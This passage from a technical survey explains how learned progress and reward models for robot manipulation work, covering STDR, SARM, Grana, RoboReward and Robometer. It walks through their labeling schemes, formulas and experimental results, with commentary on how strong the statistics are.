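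With four stages, the robot earns between 0 and 0.25 per time step in the first and between 0.75 and 1 in the last. STDR still needs the simulator to report when the task is complete. If success ends the episode, the robot can earn more by staying in the last stage than by finishing, because two time steps at 0.75 are worth more than a single reward of 1.

The expert videos show only successful attempts, but a robot that has just started learning spends most of its time in situations no expert would get into. STDR therefore checks whether the robot's camera images resemble the training data. A network compresses and reconstructs recent observations, and if the reconstruction error is large, STDR treats them as unfamiliar and sets the stage back to 0. For the progress estimate, STDR measures how far the current image features are from the expert's. As this distance grows, it relies more on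 the progress value of the most similar expert frames, and beyond a fixed limit it sets progress to 0. These checks make it harder for the robot to earn reward from a misread image, but they may also withhold reward when the robot finds a good method the experts didn't show.

Grasping needs a separate check because the gripper fills only a small part of the image. A small network estimates whether the grip is stable, and the program doesn't advance past the grasping stage until it is. When Yang and colleagues removed this check on two tasks, the reward moved to the next stage too early. The robot often continued toward the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

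### How well the inferred stages work

Yang and colleagues tested STDR on 14 simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations and four training runs for each. It did better on all of them than VIP and LIV, two reward models that compare the current image with a picture of the goal. On several difficult Meta-World tasks, it matched or beat the hand-written rewards. They report exact success rates for three ManiSkill tasks:

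| Training method | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 96% | 94% | 63% |
| Hand-written dense reward | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Imitation of the same demonstrations | 12% | 13% | 6% |
| LIV | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| VIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 0% | 0% | 1% |

These figures come from the best saved version of each policy. STDR matches the hand-written reward on pulling and pushing but scores 33 points lower on picking up, which requires a grasp. The grasp check evidently doesn't make up for the missing information about exact positions. Yang and colleagues suggest adding touch and the robot's joint readings.

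Both parts of the reward contributed. Training was slower and varied more between runs with stages alone, and the final success rate was lower with one progress estimate for the whole task and no stages.

They also trained the reward model on ten successful videos per task of a real Franka arm and tested it on new videos. The reward rose steadily in successful attempts and stayed low in failed ones, for example when the robot dropped the object. VIP and LIV kept giving high rewards after such failures. But nobody trained a policy on the real arm with these rewards, and a policy in training would produce many more kinds of failure than a few recorded videos contain. STDR assumes that the stages come in roughly the same order every time, so it suits stacking better than a task such as setting a table, where the order can vary.

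### Stages without labels for each task

Since STDR needs new videos and new networks for each task, other researchers have looked for stages that many tasks share. *DenseReward* (2026) uses the same five for every task: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. A program generates and labels examples in simulation, including failures that it creates by disturbing the robot's movements. The reward model can learn to recognize a failed grasp from these examples, without needing failures from a policy. The five stages fit most tasks that involve moving objects, but not opening a door or turning a faucet. *SARM2* (2026) uses a longer list of 22 action categories.

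*STARE-VLA* (2025) detects events in the manipulation to find where one stage ends and the next begins. Within each stage, it uses potential-based shaping.

A simple base reward can keep the stages in order even when the learned rewards may be inaccurate. In a two-stage setup in *Robometer* (2026), the robot receives −2 per time step in the first stage and −1 in the second, plus the reward model's prediction. If the predictions stay between 0 and 1, the reward per step is at most −1 in the first stage and at least −1 in the second, so a poor prediction can't make the first stage more rewarding than the second. Here the reward model also detects when the first stage is complete. If it does so too early, the robot starts receiving the higher second-stage reward without having finished the first stage, as happened when STDR lacked its grasp check.

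## Progress models for long tasks learned from video

STDR uses the clock to label progress only within each stage. Many progress models use it for the entire task. If a successful video lasts $T$ seconds, the label for the frame at time $t$ is

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

and a network learns to predict this number from the images. The labels cost nothing, because nobody has to annotate the videos. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, accept this for short tasks of fixed length, such as picking up a cup. They object to it for tasks like folding a T-shirt, where flattening the shirt takes many more movements on some attempts than on others.

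### Two recordings of the same task

Suppose a robot flattens a crumpled shirt, folds it and puts it away. Run A goes smoothly and takes 100 seconds. In run B, the shirt crumples again just before it is flat, and the run takes 300 seconds.

| Situation | Run A | Label | Run B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt crumpled | 0 s | 0 | 0 s | 0 |
| Shirt nearly flat | 15 s | 0.15 | 90 s | 0.30 |
| Shirt crumpled again | – | – | 120 s | 0.40 |
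| Shirt flat | 20 s | 0.20 | 240 s | 0.80 |
| Shirt folded | 80 s | 0.80 | 285 s | 0.95 |
| Shirt put away | 100 s | 1 | 300 s | 1 |

A flat shirt is labeled 0.20 in one run and 0.80 in the other, and 0.80 is also the label of a folded shirt in run A. Chen and colleagues report the same range for a flattened shirt. A network trained on only these two runs to minimize squared error will predict the average, 0.50, and be wrong by 0.30 both times. The failed attempt causes a different problem, because the label rises by 0.10 between 90 and 120 seconds even though the robot is undoing its own work.

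ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, adds artificial setbacks by playing parts of the training videos backward. This gives the network some examples of falling progress, but the two labels for a flat shirt still differ.

### Stage numbers as labels

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo et al., 2025) uses the number of the current stage as the label instead of the time. Its reward model, REDS, takes a short sequence of recent camera images and a written instruction for each stage, and outputs a reward. Every frame of the expert videos needs a stage label. Existing code labeled the frames in simulation, and people labeled them for a real furniture-assembly task.

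Training compares the model's rewards with the stage numbers using a distance called EPIC. After subtracting the average from each, it computes their correlation $\rho$ and sets

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance depends only on the pattern of the rewards, not their size, so rewards of 10, 20 and 30 for stages 1, 2 and 3 give a distance of 0. Rewards unrelated to the stage numbers give about 0.71. A perfect match would stay constant within each stage and give the robot no guidance there, so a second part of the training penalizes the model unless later frames of a demonstration score higher than earlier ones. A third part brings image features close to those of the matching instruction. When a robot later trains with the reward, the program picks the instruction closest to the recent images, so no person or simulator has to report the stage.

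Because expert videos contain few mistakes, Kim and colleagues train a policy with the first version of the reward, collect its imperfect attempts, and fine-tune the reward model on them. A program labels these attempts. If the match between the images and the current instruction falls below the lowest level seen in successful demonstrations, the program counts the stage as failed and assigns the rest of the episode to that stage.

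On eight simulated Meta-World tasks, policies learned faster with REDS than with other learned rewards, and on some tasks faster than with the hand-written ones. The harder test was a real robot that had to pick up a table leg, insert it into a hole and screw it in. Each policy first learned from 300 recorded demonstrations and then practiced for 150 episodes:

| Reward | Stages completed before practice | Stages completed after practice |
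|---|---|---|
| REDS | 1.10 | 2.45 |
| VIPER, based on a video prediction model | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| DrS, with a person identifying the stages | 1.05 | 1.10 |

(The figures are averages over 20 attempts.) An earlier policy, trained on 500 demonstrations without practice, had completed 1.8 stages.

REDS has trouble detecting small changes, such as the leg turning as the robot screws it in. Chen and colleagues add that its output still looks like a staircase, and that matching images to instructions becomes unreliable when two stages have similar descriptions. REDS would probably confuse "fold the left side" with "fold the right side", for example.

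### Stage first, then progress within it

Chen and colleagues' model, SARM, also needs people to mark where each stage starts and ends. From these marks, a program calculates the average share of the time that each stage takes, $\bar\alpha_k$. In the two-run example, the shares are:

| Stage | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Fold | 60% | 15% | 37.5% |
| Put away | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |

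The label for a frame in stage $k$ is then

$$y_t = \sum_{j<k} \bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t$$

where $\tau_t$ runs from 0 to 1 between the start and the end of the stage. A flat shirt now counts as 0.50 in both runs, and a folded shirt as 0.875.

SARM receives a sequence of camera images and the robot's joint positions. One network outputs the stage. A second network also receives the stage and outputs $\tau$. The formula combines the stage and $\tau$ into a progress estimate for the whole task.

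Within each stage, though, the label still rises with elapsed time. In run B, it goes from 0.19 to 0.25 while the shirt crumples. Chen and colleagues exclude recordings with serious mistakes from the training data and add videos played backward, as in ReWiND. When SARM sorted 36 real attempts at folding a shirt into successes, partial successes and failures, it got 35 right when trained with the backward videos and 30 without them, mainly because it then rated attempts too highly. ReWiND got 27 right.

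### Imitating the moments that helped

SARM's main use in these experiments is to decide which recorded actions a policy should imitate. Ordinary imitation gives every action in a demonstration the same weight, including fumbles and pauses. Progress-weighted imitation gives more weight to actions that moved the task forward. Let $\hat r$ be the change in estimated progress over a short sequence of actions, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these changes. The weight is

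$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r < 0 \\[2pt] \text{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{\hat r - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right) & \text{if } 0 \le \hat r \le \kappa \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } \hat r > \kappa \end{cases}$$

where clip limits the value to between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ is a threshold for clearly useful actions. Suppose that the mean change is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.005, and $\kappa$ is higher than both. Actions that gain 0.01 then get a weight of 0.5, actions that gain 0.005 get 0.25, and actions that lose progress get none.

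Chen and colleagues recorded 200 hours of people folding T-shirts with two remotely controlled robot arms, and used the recordings to fine-tune a pretrained policy called Pi0. They tested each version 12 times from a flat shirt and 12 times from a crumpled one:

| What the policy imitated | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equally weighted | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only the 20 hours of runs under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
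| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Selecting short recordings helped with folding but not with flattening, perhaps because the most instructive examples of flattening are long. Eight successes against none is strong evidence of a real difference, even with so few trials, because two equally good policies would produce that gap only about once in a thousand comparisons. The difference between ten and seven could easily be chance.

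### A shared vocabulary of actions

SARM needs new stage labels and a new stage network for every task. *SARM2* replaces each task's stages with a shared list of 21 actions, including picking up, placing, folding, sweeping and inserting, plus one category for everything else. The list comes from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks, and the 21 actions cover more than 90% of that time.

The stage network receives about six seconds of images from three cameras, together with the joint positions, and outputs one of the 22 categories. A second network receives the same kind of input plus the name of the task, the first frame of the episode and the predicted category. Its last layers consist of ten small networks. It uses two of them at a time, selected partly by the category, so pouring and folding can use different parts of the same model.

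The second network's target is the share of time remaining, with a minus sign:

$$r^*_t = -\frac{T - t}{T} = \frac{t}{T} - 1$$

This is elapsed time again, minus 1. A flat shirt is labeled −0.8 in run A and −0.2 in run B. Information that the robot is folding may improve the network's predictions, but it doesn't make the labels consistent. The developers chose this target because they found it easier to fine-tune on attempts of different lengths.

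On ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, 44% lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The 80% reduction claimed in the paper's summary is close to the result for the five more familiar tasks, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.006. Sorting real attempts is a better test of whether the model recognizes failure, because a model can't score well just by predicting elapsed time. SARM2 correctly sorted 33 of 36 attempts at folding shorts and 30 of 36 at cleaning a whiteboard, while ReWiND correctly sorted 21 and 22.

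### The SPIRAL training loop

The developers of SARM2 also use it as a reward for reinforcement learning on real robots. Their procedure, SPIRAL, works as follows:

1. A pretrained policy learns to imitate human demonstrations.
2. The robot makes 50 to 100 attempts with this policy. People label them, and the developers fine-tune the reward model on these labels once.
3. Reinforcement learning on the demonstrations trains a small network that adds corrections to the policy's actions.
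4. The robot makes about 100 new attempts, the reward model scores them, and training improves the corrections further. This step then repeats.

People no longer label anything in step 4, although they still have to put the objects back between attempts. Training combines the dense rewards with a signal for whether the whole attempt succeeded. After three rounds, the results were:

| Training | Shorts, starting flat | Shorts, starting crumpled | Whiteboard |
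|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 20 |
| Demonstrations with SARM2's rewards | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Three rounds with a sparse reward | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Three rounds with Robometer, fine-tuned | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| Three rounds with SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

All three versions of the loop started from the policy in the second row. Successes on crumpled shorts fell from four to two with the sparse reward, which the developers attribute to the loop reinforcing flawed attempts. That explanation is plausible, but a difference of two successes in 12 attempts is too small to establish it. SARM2's improvement over the starting policy is clearer, particularly on the whiteboard.

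The corrections are meant for small movement errors and can't repair a policy that chooses the wrong stage to work on. The list of actions also comes from two-armed robots at a table, so a robot that drives around would need a new list.

### Advance, stall or regress

ReWiND and SARM both tie progress to the order of the frames, at least within a stage. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and has people label whether the task advanced (+1), stalled (0) or regressed (−1) between one moment and a slightly later one. This simpler labeling requires no list of stages and no judgment of how complete the task is.

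The reward model receives five images taken one second apart, the joint positions and a description of the task. It outputs one of the three labels for each interval, as well as the probability that the task is complete. A program then sets progress to 1 at completion and adds up the labels to fill in the rest. For example, a run with eight intervals might produce:

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
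|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Progress afterward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The labels add up to 5, so each one moves progress by a fifth. In one of Mao and colleagues' recordings, progress falls from 86.15% to 84.62% while the robot adjusts the edge of a towel. These values equal 56/65 and 55/65, which fits a run whose labels add up to 65.

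The robot gets the same −1 whether it nudges the towel slightly out of line or drops it in a heap, so a sudden large loss of progress looks small unless the robot keeps regressing for many seconds.

The labels are quick to produce. In a comparison with five annotators, one person labeled about 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, but 100 when marking stage boundaries. After training on these labels, the model can label more recordings automatically.

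Mao and colleagues tested the method on towel folding, an eight-stage task with a two-minute limit. Plain imitation of 972 recordings succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighting the recordings by SARM's progress estimates raised the success rate to 78.5%, and using ARM's estimates in the same weighting formula raised it to 92.3%.

A change to the weighting formula brought the rate to 99.4%. Without the change, actions in a short recording get more weight even if the movement is no better, because each one covers a larger share of the task. Mao and colleagues therefore multiply each gain by the length of the recording divided by the average length. If the average is 90 seconds, steady work then gains 1/90 per second in both a 60-second recording and a 120-second one. The robot also completed 32 towels per hour instead of 18. If 99.4% is a simple share of attempts, there must have been more than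 150 of them, so chance matters much less here than in the T-shirt tests, but the result covers only one task on one kind of robot.

### Completed stages plus local progress

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, combine the two kinds of label. Their model receives images from several cameras, a description of the task, and a list of its stages in ordinary language. It answers two questions in turn: which stage is unfinished, and how much of that stage is complete? If $k$ stages come before the unfinished one, $p$ is the progress within it, and the task has $K$ stages, then

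$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}$$

One of the tasks is assembling a model airplane in nine stages. When the robot has completed six stages and is halfway through inserting a screw in the seventh, progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, the estimate falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The robot loses credit for the attempt at the screw but keeps credit for the wing it has already placed. Every stage counts equally, however long it takes, so a flat shirt would be worth 1/3 in both run A and run B.

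People mark the boundaries of the stages and note whether each stage succeeded. They also mark intervals of poor execution, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle, and of regression, such as dropping it. They don't assign any numbers. A program turns the marks into a progress curve. The curve rises 20 times as fast during normal execution as during poor execution, drops to zero for the current stage when the robot regresses, and reaches 1 when the stage succeeds.

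Cao and colleagues work through a real recording of the screw stage:

| Time in the stage | What happens | Progress in the stage | Progress in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8.3 s | The robot brings the screw toward the hole | rises to 0.88 | rises to 0.76 |
| 8.3 to 27.3 s | It loses the screw, fetches the drill, and puts it back | 0 | 0.67 |
| 27.3 to 37.2 s | It picks up the screw and inserts it | rises to 1 | rises to 0.78 |

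The 0.88 comes from a rule for interrupted attempts, which gives at most 0.95, and less if the attempt was short. Measured by elapsed time, the stage would have been 73% complete at 27.3 seconds, when the robot didn't have the screw. If the labels only recorded advance and regression, progress would have fallen gradually from its value before the drop. A long enough regression could also have lowered progress below 6/9, removing credit for finished stages.

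The model sometimes picks the wrong stage, so training includes its own wrong choices, with a target progress of 1 for a stage that is already finished and 0 for one that hasn't begun. This limits the error in the overall estimate. Suppose the true value is 6.5/9, halfway through the seventh stage. If the model picks the eighth stage and correctly predicts 0 progress within it, the estimate is 7/9, only half a stage too high. If it picks the sixth stage and correctly predicts 1, the estimate is 6/9, half a stage too low.

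### Accuracy on new and longer tasks

Cao and colleagues first trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks, starting from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. On 50 tasks that were not in the training data, its root mean square error was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for the best alternative, a general-purpose reward model called Robometer. Grana's typical error was still almost a fifth of the task. Increasing the number of different training tasks from 15 to 200 reduced the error by 35%.

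For five longer tasks, they gave each learned model 15 labeled recordings of the task and tested it on 24 to 30 others. The errors here are in stages, so 0.5 means half a stage:

| Task | Stages (up to) | Grana | Robometer | SARM2 | SARM | GPT-6 Astra, stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fire truck | 9 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
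| Airplane | 9 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Red car | 10 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| Pupgo car | 18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.81 |

The reference values follow Grana's rules for failures and recovery, so these errors measure agreement with one definition of progress. On the airplane and the red car, where Cao and colleagues describe the training in most detail, all the learned models trained on labels that follow the same rules. There, Grana also did better with 15 recordings than the other models did with 100.

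Part of the advantage comes from the 200 short tasks. Without them, Grana's error with 15 recordings was 0.38 on the airplane and 0.50 on the red car. Because Grana receives the stages as text, it needs only a new list of stages for each new task, while SARM needs a new stage network.

### GPT-6 Astra as a progress estimator

The last column of the table gives results for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which received no labeled recordings of these tasks. When Cao and colleagues asked it directly how much of the red car was complete, its error was 1.578 stages. When they asked it first which stage was unfinished and then how far along that stage was, the error fell to 0.524. The model and the videos were the same, so the improvement came from splitting the question in two.

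Most of the remaining difficulty is in recognizing the stage. GPT-6 Astra identified the correct stage 87% of the time. Grana, without any recordings of the car task, did so 69% of the time and had an error of 1.380. When GPT-6 Astra identified the stage and Grana estimated the progress within it, the error was 0.494, slightly lower than with GPT-6 Astra alone. On the task with up to 18 stages, however, GPT-6 Astra had an error of 1.81 even with the two-step question, far higher than the errors of the models that had learned from 15 recordings.

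Speed and cost also limit GPT-6 Astra's use as a reward. Grana takes about 0.16 seconds per estimate on one H100 graphics processor, while GPT-6 Astra takes 41.55 seconds to answer the two questions each estimate requires. Scoring a 340-second recording once per second with GPT-6 Astra costs about $38, or 11 cents per estimate. The brick-stacking policy of Popov and colleagues learned within 10 million time steps. Estimating progress at every step, one estimate after another, would take 18 days with Grana and 13 years with GPT-6 Astra, whose fees would total about $1.1 million. Running many queries in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the fees.

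### Paying for changes in progress

To turn progress into a reward, Cao and colleagues use its changes. For a sequence of $H = 20$ actions starting at time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \big[P(s_{t+j+1}) - P(s_{t+j})\big]$$

with a discount factor of 0.997. The level of progress would mainly show how late in the task an action took place. Fumbling with the screw at 6.5/9 would earn 0.72 per time step, while placing the first part perfectly would earn at most 0.11. Paying for the level would also reward waiting, as it did with the held brick. With changes as the reward, waiting earns nothing, and dropping the half-inserted screw costs 0.056.

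This reward is close to potential-based shaping but leaves out the $\gamma$ in front of the new value. Exact potential-based shaping would be useless as the only reward because it gives every policy the same return. Leaving out $\gamma$ makes early progress worth more than late progress, so the reward favors policies that make progress sooner.

The simpler form also lacks the guarantee that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. If a robot is halfway through inserting the screw, it can gain half a stage by finishing or lose half a stage by dropping the screw. If only this stage counts and the robot can't recover from a drop, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than half the time.

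### What 12 trials can show

Cao and colleagues tested whether better estimates lead to better policies. In one experiment, they used Grana's rewards for reinforcement learning on about 50 recorded attempts per task, without giving it any labels for those tasks. The policy inserted a star-shaped piece in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for the best alternative reward, and moved a tube from a box to a rack in 8 of 12, compared with 5.

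For the airplane and the red car, they used progress-weighted imitation. The first policy learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded 25% of the time. They then collected 12 more recordings with a method called DAgger, in which a person corrects the policy, and trained on everything. In a second round, they started from the best policy of the first and replaced these 12 recordings with 12 of its successful attempts. Each result comes from 12 trials:

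| Training | Airplane | Red car |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, equal weights | 42% | 42% |
| Round 1, weighted by SARM2 | 33% | 42% |
| Round 1, weighted by Grana | 58% | 58% |
| Round 2, equal weights | 50% | 42% |
| Round 2, weighted by Grana | 75% | 67% |

The scores of 58% and 42% represent seven and five successes in 12 trials. If both policies succeeded half the time, their scores would differ by two or more successes in over half of such comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 81% for the weighted policy and 19% to 68% for the other. Each policy would need about 140 trials for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

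Grana does better in all four comparisons with equal weights, with 31 successes in 48 trials against 21. Together they are stronger evidence than any one comparison, but still borderline.

Grana had a larger effect in a test that used it while the robot was assembling a toy tractor. A separate network could predict short videos of what would happen after different actions. When progress stalled or the robot skipped a stage, a smaller version of Grana switched this network on and chose the predicted future with the most progress. The same policy completed 9 of 10 tractors with this help and 2 of 10 without it.

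### Work that people still do

Grana requires people to write the list of stages and choose their order, and these choices determine what counts as progress. If the list has more stages for the wing, the wing makes up a larger share of the total.

People also have to label recordings. In a study with 12 annotators, Grana's labels took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for assigning progress numbers directly. Reviewers accepted 90% of Grana's labels without changes and 76% of the numerical ones. Fifteen recordings of a four-minute task therefore take about an hour and a half to label, in addition to the labeling for the 200 training tasks. The rule for interrupted attempts also needs some preparation. For the screw stage, Cao and colleagues staged failures in more than 20 trials to see how far an attempt could get before it went wrong.

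The formula also assumes that finished stages stay finished. If the wing comes loose while the robot is inserting the screw, neither possible answer is right. Picking the screw stage still gives credit for attaching the wing, while picking the wing stage removes credit for every later stage, including those that are still intact.

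## General vision-language reward models

Grana needs a list of stages for every task and works best with about 15 labeled recordings of each. A general reward model should work without either. It receives camera images and a sentence such as "put the red brick on the blue brick", and it outputs a reward.

### Matching an image to a sentence

The simplest approach measures how well an image fits a sentence. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, turns an image into a list of numbers $v$ and a sentence into another list $u$. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when they point in a similar direction:

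$$r = \frac{v \cdot u}{\|v\|\,\|u\|}$$

VLM-RM (2023) uses this kind of similarity score as the reward. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works for repetitive movements such as jumping and walking. RoboCLIP, also from 2023, can compare the robot's attempt with a single demonstration instead of a sentence.

Brick stacking shows the weakness of this approach. Suppose that the camera looks down at the table at an angle. If the red brick stands on the table just behind the blue one, it appears above it in the image, almost as it would in a finished stack. The similarities might look like this (the values are invented):

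| Situation | Similarity to "the red brick is on the blue brick" |
|---|---|
| Bricks far apart | 0.22 |
| Red brick in the gripper, partly hidden by the fingers | 0.23 |
| Red brick on the table, just behind the blue brick | 0.29 |
| Red brick on the blue brick | 0.30 |

By pushing the brick across the table, the arm gets 0.07 of the 0.08 that it could gain, without ever grasping anything. To get the last 0.01, it has to pick the brick up, and the reward drops to 0.23 while the fingers hide it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a long episode, leaving the brick where it is has a value of 29. If stacking takes $m$ time steps, it is better only if

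$$23\,(1 - 0.99^m) + 30 \times 0.99^m > 29$$

which allows at most 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds at 50 milliseconds per step. A slower arm earns more by never stacking the brick.

In Yong and colleagues' comparison, CLIP's scores showed no relation to a robot's progress in finding an object. Newer models can also mistake an almost finished task for a finished one. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, on a video of a robot moving a toy monkey to a towel. The last frame showed the toy held above the towel, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, the model wrote that the gripper had placed the toy on the cloth.

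### Progress estimates without extra training

Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a general-purpose vision-language model the frames of a video in random order and has it estimate how complete the task is in each one. The frames are shuffled because a model that received them in order could produce convincing estimates just by raising the number with each frame. Parac and colleagues used the same technique to test whether images alone reveal the order of a task.

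*TOPReward* (2026) avoids written estimates altogether. Its prompt claims that the video shows a robot completing the task, and has the model decide whether the claim is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to time } t, \text{ instruction})$$

This probability can rise long before "True" becomes the most likely answer, so it can serve as a dense reward:

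| Probability of "True" | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 1% | −4.6 |
| 10% | −2.3 |
| 100% | 0 |

Each tenfold increase in the probability of the word "True" adds 2.3 to the score. A rise from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, whether it is an early sign of success or a meaningless fluctuation. The developers chose "True" because its probability separated successes from failures most clearly. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

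### Making failures out of successes

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these may not learn to give low scores to failed attempts that look like the right task, so developers create artificial failures.

ReWiND, for example, trains on videos played partly backward. With a 10-second recording of an arm stacking a brick, a training clip might run forward to 8 seconds and then backward to 3 seconds, so its labels rise from 0 to 0.8 and fall to 0.3. But the backward part shows the hand carrying the brick back the way it came, whereas a brick that slips out of the fingers falls in a fraction of a second.

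Lee and colleagues create lower-scoring examples by pairing the same video with different instructions. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video earns 5 points for that task. It gets a lower score for "place pepper in the shelf" and the lowest for "clean the pot on the stove". The shelf instruction scores higher of the two because the robot did move the pepper. They also cut videos short to turn successful attempts into partial ones. GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans the new instructions, a smaller language model writes them, and GPT-5 mini then rejects examples whose score doesn't fit.

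Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 training examples. Some of these came from RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts scored by people. The resulting models, called RoboReward, give each episode a single score from 1 to 5.

Training on the artificial failures, made by altering instructions and shortening videos, cut the smaller model's average error from 1.45 points to 0.85 on a test set of 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. The larger model's error was 0.67, the lowest of 22 models and just below GPT-5 mini's 0.69. The test may favor GPT-5 mini, though, because that model filtered the artificial examples, and the human reviewers who made the final check could read its reasoning. On the RoboArena episodes, which people scored, the gap was wider, with an error of 0.77 for the larger model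 and 0.86 for GPT-5 mini.

### From scores to trained policies

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm. They started from a policy that rarely succeeded and improved it with DSRL, an algorithm that steers an existing policy by choosing the random noise from which it generates its actions. The arm received a reward only at the end of each episode:

| Source of the reward | Move the monkey to the towel | Open a drawer |
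|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward produced most of the improvement that a human judge did, although neither task was in its training data. Gemini scored attempts both too high and too low, giving 5 points to one that left the drawer closed and 2 points to one that opened it.

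A separate experiment in simulation helps explain why RoboReward outputs five levels instead of a yes or no. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model to recognize success and two others to estimate progress, one on a continuous scale and one in five levels. Policies learned almost as fast from either progress model as from the simulator's true reward, and much more slowly from the success model. This may be because a borderline mistake removes one level of reward on a five-point scale, but the entire reward on a yes-or-no scale. More accurate reward models also led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 over three tasks.

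### Learning from comparisons

Rewound and shortened videos only imitate failure. Real failed attempts are plentiful but hard to label with a progress score, since a robot that knocked over a brick could be called 20% or 40% done. Recognizing that a successful attempt was better is easy, so *Robometer* trains one model jointly on progress labels and comparisons between attempts.

The training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The model, based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos. It predicts the progress in each frame of the first video, the probability that the task is complete in each frame, and which video shows the task done better. The videos always have the same number of frames, so the model can't use length to judge which is better.

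The comparisons come from three sources:

- **Attempts of different quality.** The model has to prefer a success to a failure at the same task. The failure needs no progress label.
- **Recordings of different tasks.** The model has to prefer the video that matches the instruction, and the other video gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- **Rewound videos.** The model has to prefer the forward version, and the progress labels of the rewound version fall as the robot undoes its work.

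Reinforcement learning uses only the progress and success outputs. The comparisons still improve these outputs because all three share an underlying network, which must represent how good and bad attempts differ in order to choose between them.

*Robometer* measures the effect in two ways on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The first is the correlation between estimated progress and time in successful videos. The second ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts by final reward and subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of correctly ordered ones, as in the score Muslimani and colleagues used for reward functions. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

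| Training | Correlation with time in successes | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, without real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score rises from 0.31 to 0.64, while the correlation with time hardly changes. If there are no ties, this means that the share of pairs in the right order rises from about 66% to 82%. A model can therefore track progress through a successful video almost perfectly and still be a poor reward. With progress labels alone, a failed attempt ended only 0.08 below a successful one on a scale from 0 to 1.

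The same test gives a comparison of the different approaches:

| Model | Correlation with time in successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward, using Qwen3-VL | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

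ReWiND's network doesn't build on a large pretrained vision-language model, and even with a million recordings, its ranking was no better than chance. The last three rows suggest that Robometer's advantage over RoboReward comes about equally from the training method and the additional data. GPT-5 mini is no longer a good guide to what general-purpose models can do, since the newer GPT-6 Astra did well at recognizing stages in Cao and colleagues' tests.

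### What Robometer does for policies

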